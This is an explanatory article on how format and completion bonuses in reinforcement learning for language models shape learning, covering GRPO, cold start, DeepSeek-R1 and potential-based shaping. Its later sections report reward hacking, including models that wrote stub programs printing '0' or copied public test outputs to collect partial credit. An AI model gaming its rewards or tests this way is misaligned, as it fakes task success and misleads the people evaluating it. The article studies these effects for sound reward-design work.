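# Format and completion bonuses in reinforcement learning, and how they change what a model learns

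## How the reward is put together and turned into training

Format and completion bonuses are small extra rewards that developers give a language model during training for something other than a right answer, such as putting the answer inside the required tags, stopping before a length limit, or giving any answer at all. They are used in reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task, a scoring procedure grades the attempts, and an update makes attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. Developers use this method to improve models at mathematics, programming and tool use, because a program can often check the results in those fields. Training makes the model more likely to do whatever raises the total reward, including things developers did not mean to teach.

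### The training loop

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Researchers call the model a policy when they treat it as a rule that gives every possible response a probability. Each round of training begins with a prompt, such as a competition problem whose answer the developers know. The policy attempts the prompt several times, choosing tokens with some randomness so that the attempts differ. Each complete attempt is a rollout, and the rollouts for one prompt form a group. A scoring program gives each rollout a number. An optimiser then changes the model's parameters to make higher-scoring rollouts more probable and lower-scoring ones less probable, and the next round starts from the changed policy. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) describes the repeated answers, which no user reads, as measurements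 of the model's uncertainty about the prompt.

The scoring program can be a few lines long. One sample function in Hugging Face's *GRPO Trainer*, the manual page of a widely used training library, extracts whatever stands inside the box that marks the final answer, compares it with the stored answer, and returns 1 if the two match and 0 if they do not. For programming tasks the equivalent is to run tests. Another sample function checks form alone: it returns 1 if the response consists of a block in "think" tags followed by a block in "answer" tags, and 0 otherwise. (Taken literally, it also fails any response with a line break inside a block, because the dot in a Python search pattern does not match a line break unless the programmer asks for that. Such accidents are easy to miss.)

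In reinforcement learning, the model learns only from the scores of its own attempts, so even a small term in the score can matter. This differs from supervised fine-tuning, the other common way to adapt a language model, in which developers supply worked examples and the model learns to reproduce them.

### The terms of the reward

In the simplest recipe the score is the outcome reward alone, 1 for success and 0 for failure. Designers may add up to three further terms:

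*R* = outcome reward + *w* × (format followed) + finishing term + *c* × (answer given)

*R* is the total reward of one rollout. Each bracket equals 1 if its condition holds and 0 otherwise, so *w* is the size of the format bonus and *c* is the size of the answering bonus. The finishing term depends on whether the response ended properly before the token limit or, for an agent that takes many actions, the step limit. It may be a reward for ending or a penalty for running over. An abstention, an explicit refusal such as "I don't know", earns no answering bonus, but the designer may give it a separate reward, *u*. Any of these terms may be zero.

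A "completion bonus" can mean either the finishing term or the answering bonus, and the two pay for different behaviour. (To add to the muddle, a later version of Hugging Face's *GRPO Trainer* uses "completion" for the whole text of a response, finished or not.) Suppose the prompt asks for 17 × 24, which is 408, inside answer tags:

| Response | Outcome reward | Format bonus | Ended in time? | Answering bonus |
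|---|---|---|---|---|
| "408" in the tags | 1 | *w* | yes | *c* |
| "398" in the tags | 0 | *w* | yes | *c* |
| "I don't know" in the tags | 0 | *w* | yes | 0 |
| "408" without tags | 1, if the checker finds it | 0 | yes | *c* |
| Long working that runs into the limit | 0 | 0 | no | 0 |

The response "I don't know" is complete in the sense that it ends in time, but not in the sense that it gives an answer. Many checkers look for the answer only in a prescribed place, so they score a correct answer elsewhere, such as the untagged "408", as wrong. With such a checker, the outcome reward already includes a format requirement, even when *w* is 0.

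Published recipes fit the sum. *Do Thinking Tokens Help or Trap?* (2025) uses *w* = 0.1 and no other extra term, so a response scores 1.1 if it is correct and well formatted, 1.0 if it is only correct, 0.1 if it is only well formatted, and 0 if it is neither. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a survey of replication attempts, cites DAPO, a training system with a finishing term that penalises responses that hit the length limit. Hugging Face's trainer adds up the outputs of the reward functions the developer lists, with weights if the developer supplies them, and *w* is often one number in a settings file.

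### From scores to an update

Between the score and the update stands one more calculation. Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, is the algorithm that DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). Its predecessor, proximal policy optimization (PPO), needs a second model, typically about as large as the policy, to predict how well a response will score; the prediction serves as the baseline for judging the actual score. GRPO drops the second model and takes the group's own average as the baseline. The advantage of a rollout with reward *R* is

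*A* = (*R* − group average) / (group standard deviation)

where the standard deviation measures how widely the group's rewards spread. A positive advantage makes the response more likely and a negative one makes it less likely. Every token in the rollout receives the same advantage, so a reward for correct tags also reinforces whatever reasoning happened to stand between them.

Four rollouts and a plain outcome reward are enough to see how this behaves:

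| Rewards | Average | Standard deviation | Advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0.25 | 0.43 | +1.73, −0.58, −0.58, −0.58 |
| 1, 1, 0, 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | +1, +1, −1, −1 |
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |

When all four rewards are equal, each equals the average, and the formula gives 0/0. Implementations avoid this by adding a small constant to the denominator, as in *Don't Tell the Answer, Truly Guide the Reasoning During RL Rollouts* (2025), which makes every advantage exactly zero. This happens whatever the shared reward is. Four rewards of 0.1 also produce four advantages of zero, so a format bonus that every rollout earns contributes nothing to the update.

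Bay and Yearick proved that when a group contains both right and wrong rollouts and the reward is 1 or 0, GRPO's update for that prompt equals the contrast between the right and the wrong rollouts multiplied by √(*k*(*G* − *k*))/*G*, where *k* of the *G* rollouts are right. This multiplier is the standard deviation of the group's rewards. It is largest at an even split and zero when the group is unanimous. Because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, the effect of a small *w* need not stay small once the group contains rewards other than 1 and 0. *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training* (2026) calls prompts with unanimous groups "zero-variance prompts". *DAPO* (2025) discards them and samples further prompts until the batch holds only groups with both successes and failures.

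### The cold start

A group in which every rollout is right does little harm, since the model can already do the task, but all-wrong groups occur on the prompts where it most needs to improve. If the policy solves a prompt with probability *p*, a group of *G* independent rollouts contains no success with probability (1 − *p*)^*G*. At a 5% success rate, that is 66% of groups of eight and 44% of groups of sixteen. At 0.1%, it is 98% of groups of sixteen. Bay and Yearick applied the same reasoning, with all-right groups included, to Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 problems with measured solve rates, and found that 44% of groups of eight would produce no update. Sampling more rollouts per prompt makes such groups less common, but it takes more compute and doesn't help if the model never succeeds. Bay and Yearick calculated that capturing 95% of the update a very large group would give takes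 11 rollouts on a prompt the model solves half the time and 69 on one it solves 5% of the time.

The cold-start problem is an early phase in which the model almost never succeeds, so the outcome reward gives no signal. *S-GRPO* (2026) describes it for specialised visual tasks with strict checkers, where whole groups of attempts fail and learning stalls. In *Video Models Can Reason with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), an experiment on video models that solve puzzles by generating footage, a success-only reward gave usable signal on mazes, which the starting model could already solve fairly often. It gave very little signal on the harder puzzles FlowFree and Sokoban, where initial success was close to zero.

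Partial credit is the natural remedy, and designers use it mainly to address cold start. If all four rollouts in a group have wrong answers but two follow the format, a format bonus makes the rewards *w*, *w*, 0, 0, so the advantages are no longer zero. The model can learn from the group again, but it learns the format. Whether this leads to right answers depends on whether bad formatting was preventing them.

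Credit can also be tied more closely to the task. In *T1*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained an agent that operates a computer's command line, sometimes for more than 300 actions per task. Their first run rewarded only full success. It raised the base model's score from 43.8% to 47.2% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 command-line tasks, but never reached the 49.4% of a version trained on examples alone. They then rewarded each check that the agent's work passed, and the main run reached 64.0%. This comparison somewhat overstates the effect of the reward, because the main run also started from the better model, used different training tasks and had a second, previously trained model to supply the baseline. The training used PPO with one rollout per task, so a shortage of successes is evidently not a problem only for GRPO.

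Denser rewards do not always help. In *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, Prakash and Buvanesh (2025) trained a small model (1.5 billion parameters) on a path-finding puzzle that it never solved at the start. The puzzle used a star-shaped graph with ten branches of length ten. A plain outcome reward failed, and so did three methods meant for sparse rewards, two of which score individual steps of the reasoning. Those two methods credit a step for raising the chance of eventual success, so the credit is zero when no attempt ever succeeds. When a stronger model estimated that chance instead, the step credits were non-zero about half the time or more, but the trained model still failed, and its responses often decayed into repeated characters or words.

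Prakash and Buvanesh got the model to learn by mixing in an equal share of easier graphs, with five branches of length five, and leaving the reward unchanged. The easier graphs had to be chosen carefully, because on graphs with only two branches, or with very short paths, the model learned habits that did not carry over to the hard puzzle. They did not try a format bonus, and they tested only one small model on one puzzle, so their result cannot settle what such a bonus would do elsewhere. It is still evidence against the assumption that any non-zero signal will get a stalled model to start learning.

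### DeepSeek-R1 and the problem of reward hacking

DeepSeek released its reasoning model in January 2025 and later published a revised account in *Nature*. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes the best-known format bonus, which was used to train a first model, R1-Zero. This model learned by reinforcement learning directly from a base model, without worked examples. Its prompt template called for reasoning in think tags, then an answer in answer tags. GRPO compared 16 rollouts per question on the sum of an accuracy reward and a format reward, weighted equally. The accuracy reward used rule-based checks. In mathematics, the model had to put its answer in a specified form, such as a box, so that it could be compared with the known result. In programming, the checks were test cases. A rollout received the format reward for placing its reasoning in think tags. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*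 (2026), a secondary account, writes each reward as 0 or 1, which makes *w* = 1. A rollout then gets 2 for a correct answer in the right format, 1 for meeting only one of these conditions, and 0 for meeting neither.

DeepSeek said it used the format term because tags that separate the reasoning from the answer make the reasoning easier to interpret and analyse. It set requirements only for structure, not for reflection or any particular problem-solving strategy, because it wanted to observe what the model would develop unprompted. It did not give cold start as a reason for the format term, and R1-Zero already had some ability when training began. The model started at 15.6% on AIME 2024, a demanding school mathematics competition, and reached 71.0% in the January account, though that rise reflects the whole training method and does not measure the effect of the format term alone. For the later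 R1 model, DeepSeek did worry about an unstable early phase, so it first fine-tuned the model on thousands of worked examples. It called these examples "cold-start data", so "cold start" in the literature may refer to the early training problem or to the fine-tuning used to address it.

DeepSeek also chose rules over a neural reward model, a second network that grades responses, partly because it had found such models prone to reward hacking in large-scale training. Reward hacking means raising the measured reward without doing the intended task better. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) gives the first formal definition, in which reward hacking occurs when optimising an imperfect proxy reward leads to poor performance as measured by the true reward.

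Skalse and colleagues also proved that reward hacking is hard to rule out. Across all possible policies, including those that choose actions at random, a proxy reward is safe in every case only if it or the true reward is constant, and a model can't learn anything from a constant reward. Rule-based rewards therefore reduce the opportunities for hacking but don't eliminate them. Hugging Face's example format check, modelled on DeepSeek's, gives the full bonus even when the think block is empty.

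## Deciding whether a format bonus is needed

Since a format bonus can lead to reward hacking, a designer should first check that the training run has a problem the bonus would solve. Usually the problem is that software can't read the output. A strict checker misses correct answers outside the prescribed place, and one missing bracket can stop an agent's tool call, such as a database search, from running. Developers may also want the reasoning kept separate from the answer, as DeepSeek did, so that they can study the reasoning or hide it from users.

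Of these situations, the case for a bonus is strongest when the format separates the reasoning from the answer. This separation has no bearing on whether the answer is right, so the outcome reward doesn't encourage it unless the parser requires it. The case is weaker for tool calls, where the syntax is part of the task. A malformed call usually makes the task fail, so the outcome reward already discourages it, though only indirectly and at the end of a long rollout. In mathematics, the box only makes scoring easier, and a better parser may work instead of a bonus.

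### Learning the format from the accuracy reward

The simplest alternative to a format bonus is a clear prompt. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* concluded that explicit format rewards may be unnecessary in some cases, because a model with a good prompt can learn the format from the accuracy reward. The survey lists Open-Reasoner-Zero, Oat-Zero and MiMo-7B-RL-Zero as replications that used only an accuracy reward. Many others, including Logic-RL, TinyZero and DeepScaleR, added a format reward.

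The survey's conclusion is based on the first of these projects. *Open-Reasoner-Zero* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) started from Qwen2.5 base models, which had been trained only to continue text. The prompt described the think and answer tags, repeated that the answer must go inside the answer tags, and ended with an opening think tag, so every response began inside the reasoning. The reward was 1 for a correct answer inside the answer tags and 0 for anything else. Even before this training, the models often produced well-formed responses, and compliance with the format rose quickly in the first stage.

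Hu and colleagues' 32-billion-parameter model, trained without a format bonus, reached 48.1% on AIME 2024 and 92.2% on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. DeepSeek's comparable run from the same base model reached 47.0% and 91.6%. Hu and colleagues needed about a tenth as many training steps, but they also used different data and trained with PPO instead of GRPO. A recipe without the bonus can therefore produce a strong model, but these results can't establish that leaving the bonus out helped.

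This recipe still rewards format through its checker, but only if the model sometimes produces a tagged, correct answer by itself. If the model uses the tags in 2% of its responses and 30% of those are correct, then 0.6% of rollouts earn a reward, and 91% of groups of sixteen contain no success. If it uses the tags in 87% of its responses at the same accuracy, fewer than 1% of groups contain no success. A format bonus would help in the first case, but its effect would be limited because 72% of the groups would contain no tagged response to reward.

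A parser that accepts the right answer anywhere in the response removes the pressure to use the requested format. In a small experiment from 2026, a researcher trained a Qwen model with half a billion parameters on 100 grade-school arithmetic problems. With a reward for the right number anywhere in the response, accuracy rose from 0.258 to 0.335, but the share of responses using the requested answer tags fell from 0.390 to 0.062. A reward of 0.7 for accuracy and 0.3 for format raised accuracy to 0.325 and tag use to 0.838. These are single runs, but the fall in tag use makes sense because nothing in the first reward favoured the tags.

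A strict parser can also reject correct answers. The same researcher compared three parsers on 500 responses, 140 of which were right. A parser that read only the answer tags accepted 44 of the 140. One that took the last number in the response accepted 128, plus 5 wrong responses. The loosest accepted the right number anywhere in the response. It accepted 135 of the 140 but also 57 wrong responses, because the right number often appeared somewhere in the working. The last-number parser was clearly the most accurate for this model, though it would do badly on answers that are not numbers.

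Few of these projects compared the same training with and without a format reward. *Limits of Generalization in RLVR* (2025) made this comparison on one task, finding the longest increasing subsequence in a list of numbers. (RLVR is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which a program can check.) With the answer reward alone, responses soon became short. With a format reward added, they stayed about as long as the base model's, and nearly all of them contained Python code, compared with 35.1% before training. The model did not work through the code to reach its answers, and final accuracy was similar with or without the format reward, so the bonus changed the style of the responses without improving the model's skill at the task.

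*Shaping Reasoning Through Rewards*, a bachelor's thesis by Pradipta, compared three rewards on a small Qwen model, with five runs each. The simplest reward, 0.8 for accuracy and 0.2 for format, led to a score of 48.4% on grade-school problems. The other two added terms for features such as length and repetition, and led to scores of 22.8% and 29.9%. The result is evidence against adding many terms, but it doesn't show much about the effect of the format term itself, because all three rewards included a format requirement.

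### Strict rules and weak base models

Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *SimpleRL-Zoo*, trained ten base models from several families on about 8,000 mathematics problems each, with a reward for correctness only. All ten improved. Llama-3.1-8B, one of the weaker ones, went from an average of 10.6% to 22.0% on six mathematics benchmarks. Elaborate instructions often made training unstable for the weaker models, so Zeng and colleagues gave them simpler prompts.

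Zeng and colleagues then tested a strict rule that gave any response without a boxed answer a score of −1. Llama-3.1-8B's responses quickly grew longer without becoming more accurate, and training collapsed. Qwen-2.5-7B followed the rule from the start but did worse later in training, and its reasoning became much shorter. They attribute these results to a loss of exploration. Many base models can't yet follow the format, so the rule penalizes correct attempts along with wrong ones.

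The arithmetic supports Zeng and colleagues. Under this rule, a correct answer outside the box scores −1 and a wrong answer inside it scores 0, so a model that rarely solves a problem does best to focus on putting its answer in the box. But a penalty of 1 is large. With a bonus of 0.1 and a parser that could find unboxed answers, a correct unboxed answer would still score well above a wrong boxed one, and Zeng and colleagues did not test that setup. Their experiment is good evidence against harsh format penalties on weak models but only indirect evidence against small bonuses.

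### A short supervised warm-up

Developers can also teach the format by example before reinforcement learning begins. Zeng and colleagues did this with Mistral-Small-24B, using about 15,000 short worked solutions. This warm-up raised accuracy at first, but after reinforcement learning the warmed-up models were less accurate than the model trained without it, and 500 steps of warm-up lowered final accuracy more than 100 did. The warmed-up models also checked their work and tried alternatives less often. The examples had taught them to write short solutions as well as to follow the format, and Zeng and colleagues suggest that examples with long reasoning might avoid the problem.

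Another remedy is to take the examples from the model itself. Xin, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Surrogate Signals from Format and Length*, sampled responses from Qwen2.5-Math-7B during training, kept those with the right format, and fine-tuned the model on them. They compared this with fine-tuning on ready-made solutions and with two kinds of GRPO, and measured the results on MATH-500:

| Training | Answers right | Format right |
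|---|---|---|
| None | 61.7% | 87.3% |
| GRPO, correctness reward | 74.0% | 95.0% |
| GRPO, format reward only | 70.1% | 96.3% |
| Fine-tuning on ready-made solutions | 51.3% | 88.7% |
| Fine-tuning on the model's own well-formatted responses | 71.3% | 95.0% |

Ready-made solutions barely improved the format and made the answers worse. Using the model's own responses worked as well as a format reward and didn't require choosing a reward weight. This doesn't work for a model that never produces the format, which needs examples from elsewhere. The second row also supports Hu and colleagues, since a correctness reward alone brought compliance to within about a point of what the format reward achieved.

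### Training on format alone

The most surprising row in that table is the third. A reward that ignored the answer raised accuracy by more than eight points. Xin and colleagues gave 1 for a box with valid mathematical content and 0 otherwise, so an empty box or a garbled formula earned nothing. In a second version they added a length reward, which peaked at half the maximum length and could be positive only if the format was right. They trained six models and averaged the results over AIME 2024, AMC 2023 (an easier competition) and MATH-500:

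| Starting model | Before | Correctness | Format only | Format and length | Format-only gain as share of correctness gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 27.1 | 43.1 | 41.0 | 43.5 | 87% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 36.6 | 53.0 | 51.6 | 56.8 | 91% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-72B | 56.2 | 64.5 | 62.6 | 62.7 | 77% |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B | 0.3 | 13.1 | 13.2 | 13.7 | 101% |
| Llama-3.1-8B variant | 18.7 | 38.7 | 30.4 | 35.7 | 59% |
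| Mathstral-7B | 23.6 | 32.9 | 27.7 | 31.8 | 44% |

On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the correctness and format-only runs improved at a similar rate for about 15 steps, when most of the improvement came. The format-only run then stopped improving. With the length term, it improved further and finished with a higher average than the correctness run. That lead is slim, and more than half of it comes from AIME, where the two runs differ by two problems worth 3.3 points each. The length term also needs to peak at some length and then fall. When Xin and colleagues reproduced an earlier reward that kept growing with length, 52.9% of responses were hitting the length limit by step 54.

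Xin and colleagues attribute the gains to better use of knowledge the model already had. Given 64 attempts per problem, the untrained 7B model solved 94.0% of MATH-500 problems at least once, and none of the trained versions did noticeably better. They expect the method to help little when a model is weak at the task.

In the small 2026 experiment, which rewarded the model only for using answer tags, compliance rose from 0.438 to 1.000, but accuracy fell from 0.228 to 0.025. Most of the loss in accuracy came within 20 steps. The model may have stopped working the problems out, since a bare number in tags would have earned the full reward, but the experiment did not isolate a cause.

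The two studies differ in nearly everything that could matter. One used models trained heavily on mathematics, rewarded valid mathematics in a box, and trained on thousands of problems. The other used a small general-purpose model, rewarded tags, and trained on a hundred problems. The second study also scored accuracy by the last number in the response, so better use of the tags could not by itself raise the score or hide any harm to the reasoning. Only the choice of model has been tested directly, in Xin and colleagues' own table, where the format-only share of the gain ranges from 44% to 101%. The effects of the format, the amount of data and the parser remain guesses.

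### How much of the gain is easier reading

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO, using a different reward in each run. Its MATH-500 score rose 29.1 points when they rewarded correct answers, 24.1 when they rewarded wrong answers, 21.4 when they assigned rewards by coin flip, and 13.8 when they rewarded any response with a non-empty `\boxed{}`. On Llama and OLMo models, the last three rewards mostly gave no gain or lowered scores. Shao and colleagues therefore warned against judging a reward by its effect on Qwen models alone.

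The starting score matters as much as the gains. Shao and colleagues measured 49.4% for the untrained model and 63.2% after training with the format reward. But Zeng and colleagues measured 63.6% for the same untrained model on the same test, and Xin and colleagues got 50.8% or 61.7% depending on the sampling settings. The whole gain from the format reward is therefore within the range of scores reported for the untrained model. Rewarding correct answers raised the score to 78.5%, which is above that range.

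In an essay on seven papers reporting improvements from reinforcement learning, Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that low baselines account for part of those improvements. A table in *Spurious Rewards*, Graphcore Research's summary of the dispute, lists a previously reported gain of 16.4 points from a format reward, which falls to about zero after the baseline is adjusted. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) similarly found that the prompt template had lowered the untrained model's score, and that training largely restored the score it would have had without the template.

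*Same Answer, New Box* (Lyu, 2026) measured how much of the gain from training came from answer format. Lyu generated answers from four released 7B models, three from SimpleRL-Zoo and one from an earlier project by the same group, and from their base models, then scored the same text in two ways. On multiple-choice tests outside mathematics, the trained models gained an average of 22.5 points when scored by answer-extraction programs copied from public code, but 4.0 points when scored by a program that accepted a plainly stated answer, in a box or in a sentence. So 82% of the gain was a change in where the models wrote their answers. The figure was 77% when language models read the responses instead. Adding a request for a box to the prompt lowered the 82% only to 79%.

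The effect is not universal. On free-form mathematics, the base models already boxed nearly all their readable answers, and the difference between the box-only programs and Lyu's almost disappeared. The difference was also close to zero for a 32B model with a different training recipe. The SimpleRL-Zoo models were trained with a correctness reward and no format term, so removing a format bonus does not protect an evaluation from apparent gains due to formatting.

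Formatting may not account for everything Shao and colleagues saw, and researchers have tested several other explanations:

- **Reasoning in code.** Qwen2.5-Math-7B often writes Python as part of its reasoning, without running it, and its answers are right 60.9% of the time when it does and 28.0% when it does not. Training raised the habit from 65% of responses to over 90%. Shao and colleagues encouraged it by other means as well, and scores rose. But *Mirage or Method?* (2025) found that uninformative rewards helped a Llama model on two kinds of logic puzzle although it almost never wrote code, so code can't be the whole story.
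- **Clipping.** GRPO limits how far one update can move the probability of a token. The 2026 conference version of *Spurious Rewards* argues that this limit favours habits the model already has, even under random rewards. Xin and colleagues switched clipping off and their format-and-length run still averaged 55.0, against 36.6 before training. Clipping is not what made their method work.
- **Memorised test problems.** Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct the rest in 54.6% of cases, according to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), against 3.8% for a Llama model. Yet Xin and colleagues' format-only training also raised the average on three test sets they considered uncontaminated, from 5.2% to 14.6%. Chen et al. (2026), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, likewise found that spurious rewards can help where contamination is not the cause.

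*Checking the Checkers* treats the dispute over random rewards as open, because the studies use different prompts, models and clipping settings. It is clearer that a large early gain from a format reward on a Qwen mathematics model is weak evidence that the reward has taught the model any mathematics. Rescoring the stored outputs with a second parser will show how much of the gain remains.

### A format reward that no response could earn

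Software sometimes causes low format compliance. Early in 2025, the developers of Open-R1, Hugging Face's public replication of DeepSeek-R1, noticed that small models that DeepSeek had trained on R1's outputs seemed not to respond to the format reward, though ordinary Qwen and Llama models responded almost at once. In *Chat template foot gun with DeepSeek distilled models*, a discussion thread on the project's page, lewtun traced the problem to the chat template, the code that turns a conversation into the text a model reads. DeepSeek's template put the opening think tag into the prompt, so the tag was never in the response that the reward function checked. When a developer passed a finished response through the template again, the template also deleted everything up to the closing think tag.

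No response could match the required pattern, so the format reward was 0 for every rollout and added nothing to the update. The run continued without an error. One contributor fixed the check by adding the missing tag before matching, and the project later let users supply their own template. As lewtun pointed out, these models already separated their reasoning and probably did not need the reward. The format function also required answer tags, which the models did not naturally write.

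Hu and colleagues' prompt opens the think tag in the same way, but this causes no trouble because their scorer checks only the answer tags. The fault came from the combination of template and checker. A developer can catch it in minutes by running a perfect hand-written response through the whole pipeline and confirming that it gets full marks.

However, a format reward of 0 is not always caused by a bug. Another contributor to the thread trained a small model, SmolLM2-1.7B-Instruct, with and without warm-up (most likely a gradual increase in the learning rate, not supervised training). The model learned both rewards with warm-up, but without it, accuracy improved faster and the format reward stayed at 0.

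### Measuring before training

A designer can mostly decide whether a format bonus is needed by sampling a few hundred responses from the model before training, with the same prompt and settings that training will use. The designer measures compliance, which is the share of responses that follow the format, and the solve rate, which is the share with a correct answer in any format. Measuring the solve rate requires a lenient parser or a human reader. The designer then scores the same responses with the training parser. The solve rate minus this score is the share of responses that are correct but would be marked wrong in training. If that share is small, better formatting can't recover many correct answers.

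| Compliance | Solve rate | What to try |
|---|---|---|
| High | High | Leave the bonus out. The accuracy reward and a parser that reads the required place should maintain the format. |
| High | Low | Leave the bonus out. It would pay for what the model already does; easier problems or a better starting model address the real difficulty. |
| Low | High | Improve the parser and simplify the prompt first. If a tool or a reader needs the exact format, fine-tune briefly on the model's own well-formed responses or add a small bonus. |
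| Low | Low | Do not rely on a bonus alone, which may teach the form and nothing else. Use a simple prompt, a short warm-up and easier problems. |
| Exactly zero | Any | Test the pipeline with a hand-written response. If it passes, the model needs examples, because a bonus cannot reward a format that never appears. |

No study has established how low format compliance must be before a bonus is needed. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, at 87.3% compliance, did not need one to reach 95%, while a model at 2% would struggle to learn from a strict parser alone. For models in between, a short trial is more informative than a rule. Xin and colleagues saw most of the format learning within about 15 steps, so a designer can train for a few dozen steps without the bonus and add it only if compliance does not rise.

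## Working out what a partial reward pays for

A correct, well-formatted answer always receives a higher reward than a wrong one (1.1 versus 0.1 when *w* is 0.1), so it is not obvious why a small bonus should teach a model anything undesirable.

But this comparison ranks finished responses, and a model can't just choose the correct one. Training shifts probability between ways of responding, such as working through a problem or printing something short, and the average reward for each depends on how often it succeeds. Training also moves in small steps from the model's starting point, so the model may take a long time to learn to produce the highest-scoring response.

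### Extra rewards that cancel out

The problem is older than language models. *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) describes a learner that other researchers had trained to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal. The learner got a small reward whenever it moved closer to the goal and no penalty for moving away, so it learned to ride in circles near the start, earning a little reward on every lap.

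Their remedy is potential-based shaping. The designer gives every state of the task a number Φ, its potential, which expresses how promising that state is. For a language model, a state is the prompt plus the text written so far. A step from state *s* to state *s*′ then earns an extra reward of

*F* = Φ(*s*′) − Φ(*s*)

so a step forward earns exactly what the same step backward costs. (The general formula multiplies Φ(*s*′) by a discount factor, which is 1 here.) Over an episode, meaning one complete run at the task, the intermediate potentials cancel:

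[Φ(*s*₁) − Φ(*s*₀)] + [Φ(*s*₂) − Φ(*s*₁)] + … + [Φ(*s*ₙ) − Φ(*s*ₙ₋₁)] = Φ(*s*ₙ) − Φ(*s*₀)

Riding the bicycle in a circle would earn no extra reward, since each lap ends where it began. If every final state has a potential of 0, the extra reward adds up to −Φ(*s*₀) for every rollout from a given prompt. This raises or lowers every policy's expected reward by the same amount, so their ranking does not change. Ng and colleagues also proved that no other extra reward for individual steps guarantees this on every task.

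A format bonus fails the test for potential-based shaping. Suppose the potential rises from 0 to *w* when a response closes its answer tags. A potential-based scheme would add *w* to the reward at that moment and subtract it when the response ends. An ordinary format bonus is never subtracted, so a well-formatted rollout keeps an extra *w* that a badly formatted one doesn't get.

Designers who use GRPO can't fix this by switching to potential-based shaping. Such shaping adds the same total to every rollout in a group, and GRPO's update cancels any amount they all receive, so it can only help an algorithm that gives credit to individual steps. A format bonus influences GRPO because it doesn't cancel in this way.

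The format bonus also changes the ranking of policies, even though the best response stays the same. Suppose a policy works through hard problems, gets 2% of them right and follows the format in 70% of its responses. With *w* = 0.1, it earns an average of 0.02 + 0.07 = 0.09, less than the 0.1 earned by a policy that always prints an empty pair of tags. With the outcome reward alone, the first policy would rank higher, averaging 0.02 while the second earned 0.

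### When an honest attempt can lose the bonus

The empty tags earn more in that comparison because 30% of the honest attempts miss the format. The same problem appeared in an experiment in *Agnostics* (Boruch-Gruszecki, Zi and colleagues, 2025), which trained models to write programs in languages with little public code, such as Lua, OCaml and Fortran. Each program had to read some input and print an answer, which a checker compared with the expected output. The normal reward was 1 for passing all the tests and 0 otherwise. The experiment gave 0.2 to a program that ran without an error but printed the wrong output.

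That is not a format bonus in the narrow sense, but it too gives credit for a property that a program can have without solving the problem. Suppose an honest attempt passes the tests with probability *p* and crashes with probability *q*, where crashing includes failing to compile and running out of time. The remaining attempts run and print something wrong, so the average reward is

*p* + 0.2 × (1 − *p* − *q*)

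The alternative is a stub answer, which has the required form but no real attempt inside. A program that only prints "0" never crashes, so it earns 0.2 every time (and occasionally 1, if "0" happens to be right). An honest attempt earns more than the stub when

*p* + 0.2 × (1 − *p* − *q*) > 0.2

which simplifies to 0.8*p* > 0.2*q*, or *p* > *q*/4. If 40% of attempts crash, the model must solve more than 10% of the problems before trying is worthwhile. If attempts never crash, any solve rate above zero is enough.

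In Boruch-Gruszecki and colleagues' OCaml work, Qwen3-4B solved about 1% of the benchmark problems before training. A second language model, used to sort the bugs, classified 55% of a sample of its programs as having syntax errors. At those rates, a real attempt would have averaged at most about 0.1 under the partial reward, half of what a stub would get. This is only a calculation, because they did not run the partial-reward experiment in OCaml.

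The threshold is slightly different when the bonus is added to the outcome reward. If *q* is now the share of honest attempts that lose the bonus, an honest attempt earns *p* + *w*(1 − *q*) on average and a stub earns *w*, so the honest attempt earns more when *p* > *wq*. In mathematics, *q* includes attempts that hit the token limit before the answer tags close.

| Credit for form | Solve rate needed to beat a stub | Needed if 40% of attempts lose the credit |
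|---|---|---|
| 0.1 on top of the outcome reward | *p* > 0.1*q* | 4% |
| 0.2 on top of the outcome reward | *p* > 0.2*q* | 8% |
| 0.2 instead of the outcome reward, as in *Agnostics* | *p* > 0.25*q* | 10% |
| 1 on top of the outcome reward, as for R1-Zero | *p* > *q* | 40% |

Boruch-Gruszecki and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on Lua twice with the partial reward and compared the results with their normal model. The scores are the percentage of attempts that passed all the tests:

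| Training reward | Multi-language benchmark, in Lua | Held-out problems |
|---|---|---|
| Full success only | 23.00 | 24.76 |
| With partial credit, first run | 18.57 | 13.33 |
| With partial credit, second run | 20.16 | 15.62 |

The benchmark column is weak evidence that partial credit hurts performance. While choosing their settings, Boruch-Gruszecki and colleagues made 15 other Lua runs without partial credit, possibly on an earlier version of the training problems, and these scored between 19.40 and 21.98. The two that used the same group size and sampling temperature as the normal model scored 19.87 and 21.58. The normal model's 23.00 was therefore high even for a run without partial credit, and the second partial-credit run falls within the usual range. The held-out results are stronger evidence, because the partial-credit models solved roughly ten to twelve fewer of the 105 problems,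 though this comparison still rests on a single normal run. The model still learned with partial credit, since the untrained model scored only 11 on the benchmark.

During training, reward from partial credit rose faster than reward from full success. The programs are the clearest evidence. The model often called its answer a "draft" and then wrote a program that ignored the problem and, for instance, printed a fixed string like "0". Boruch-Gruszecki and colleagues also tried rewarding programs that passed only the public tests, which are the examples shown in the prompt. Models tended to copy the expected outputs of those examples into the program. This shortcut was also safer than a real attempt, because the prompt already contained everything needed to get the credit.

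An average over the whole training set can hide this incentive, because the threshold applies to each prompt separately. Here is an invented training set with three equal groups of prompts and a bonus of 0.1:

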